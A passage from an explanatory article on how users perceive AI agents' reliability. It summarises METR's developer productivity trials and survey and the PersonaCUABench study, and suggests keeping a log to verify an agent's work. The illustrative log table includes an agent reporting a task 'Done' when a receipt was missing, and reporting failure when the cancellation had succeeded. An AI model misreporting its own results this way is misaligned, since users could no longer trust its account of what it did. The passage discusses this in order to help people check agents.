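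Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to discourage people more than errors on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's theory implies. The difference was small and not statistically significant. Participants may have spotted the pattern more easily in this study because they saw ten similar tasks in order of difficulty and a summary of the results.

All these experiments concern single outputs, such as an answer or a diagram. A user who trusts an agent to make a booking because it restated her request perfectly is extrapolating further, from understanding to execution. The experiments don't measure how often people do that.

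### Developers who felt faster

The best-known example of a mistaken impression comes from experienced programmers. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For most tasks, a random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

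The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings than the developers did, with economists forecasting 39 percent and machine-learning researchers 38 percent.

The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task, and these records showed the slowdown even though their overall impression didn't reflect it. The coin flip also mattered, because they would otherwise have had no comparable tasks done without AI.

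METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). In the table, a negative number means developers were faster with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
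| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The lower pay, 50 dollars an hour instead of 150, probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

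The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than measured. It believes developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

In May, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and, depending on the question, made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people may use AI for quick extra jobs of little value, such as building an elaborate chart of their data.

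METR warns that these survey answers may not match reality. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

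The trials and the survey measure productivity, not an agent's reliability. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes ten minutes. Even if the agent fails half the time and the user then does the job herself, the average time falls to 40 minutes. An agent that always succeeds can still slow her down if checking its work takes longer than doing the job. The developers' mistake shows that people can misjudge even a tool's effect on their own working day, but it doesn't show how often the tool failed.

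### What impressions are good for

Users try agents on work that no benchmark covers, such as a company's private code or a family's travel plans. They also see consequences that a benchmark's checker wasn't written to look for. One serious failure can show that an agent isn't safe to leave alone with a task, though even ten successes can't show that it is.

Users also want things that a fixed test leaves out. Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026) used a language model to simulate 44 users who asked for the same 74 tasks in their own words. One, an older person hiring a freelancer, wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent, so the agent prepared the offer and stopped. The checker recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer, but the simulated user rated the agent 5 out of 5. Requested stops like this accounted for 11.2 percent of the runs that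 lost points.

Agents could also pass the test and still disappoint the user. When agents met every requirement of the original task, the simulated users gave them the top rating only 62.7 percent of the time, and 3 or lower 25.9 percent of the time. A model played these users and gave the ratings, so real people might have reacted differently. Still, an agent that ignores a user's request to ask first has failed that user, and the original checker couldn't detect this kind of failure.

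Impressions can be too harsh as well. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some mistakes by a parenting chatbot that usually gave useful answers. All the mistakes were equally useless, but some were stranger than others, like answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. An odd mistake may be weak evidence of how often an agent fails, so people who give up on an agent because of one may miss a useful tool.

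### Keeping a log

A user can turn her impressions into a rough measurement by keeping a record of each task. Before she sees the result, she writes down the request, what has to be true when the task is done, and how likely she thinks success is. When the agent stops, she adds what it reported and what she found when she checked.

| Request | What has to be true | Her forecast | Agent's report | What she found |
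|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move Thursday's flight to Friday | One booking, bag included, at most $50 extra | 80% | Done | Correct |
| File March expenses | All 14 receipts in one claim | 90% | Done | One receipt missing |
| Cancel the hotel | No booking, full refund | 70% | Couldn't cancel | Cancelled and refunded |

She should check the airline's website or the expense system rather than rely on the agent's message. The second entry counts as a failure and the third as a success, whatever the agent reported. Some errors surface late, such as a refund that never arrives, so she can check again after a week or two. If checking everything takes too long, she can check a random sample, but checking only the results that look suspicious would make the agent seem worse than it is.

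The log should cover every task of a chosen kind over a set period, including those she gave up on. If she leaves out baggage cases, she should write that down, because the results then apply only to flights without bags. She should also note the model and the app, and start a new count when either changes. Repeating a few harmless tasks, such as finding the cheapest Friday flight without booking it, would show whether the agent is consistent.

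Suppose an agent reports 19 successes in 20 tasks, and a user confirms 15 of them. Her best estimate of its success rate is 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent. With 75 successes in 100 tasks, it would run from about 65 to 83 percent. She can also compare her forecasts with the results. If those forecasts averaged 90 percent, she has probably been trusting the agent too much.

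To tell misunderstanding from failed execution, a user could ask a fresh copy of the agent what the request requires, using her original words, and record the answer next to the result. To find out whether the agent saves time, she needs to do some tasks without it. She could list suitable tasks in advance, flip a coin for each to decide whether to use the agent, and record her own time, including time spent checking and fixing its work.
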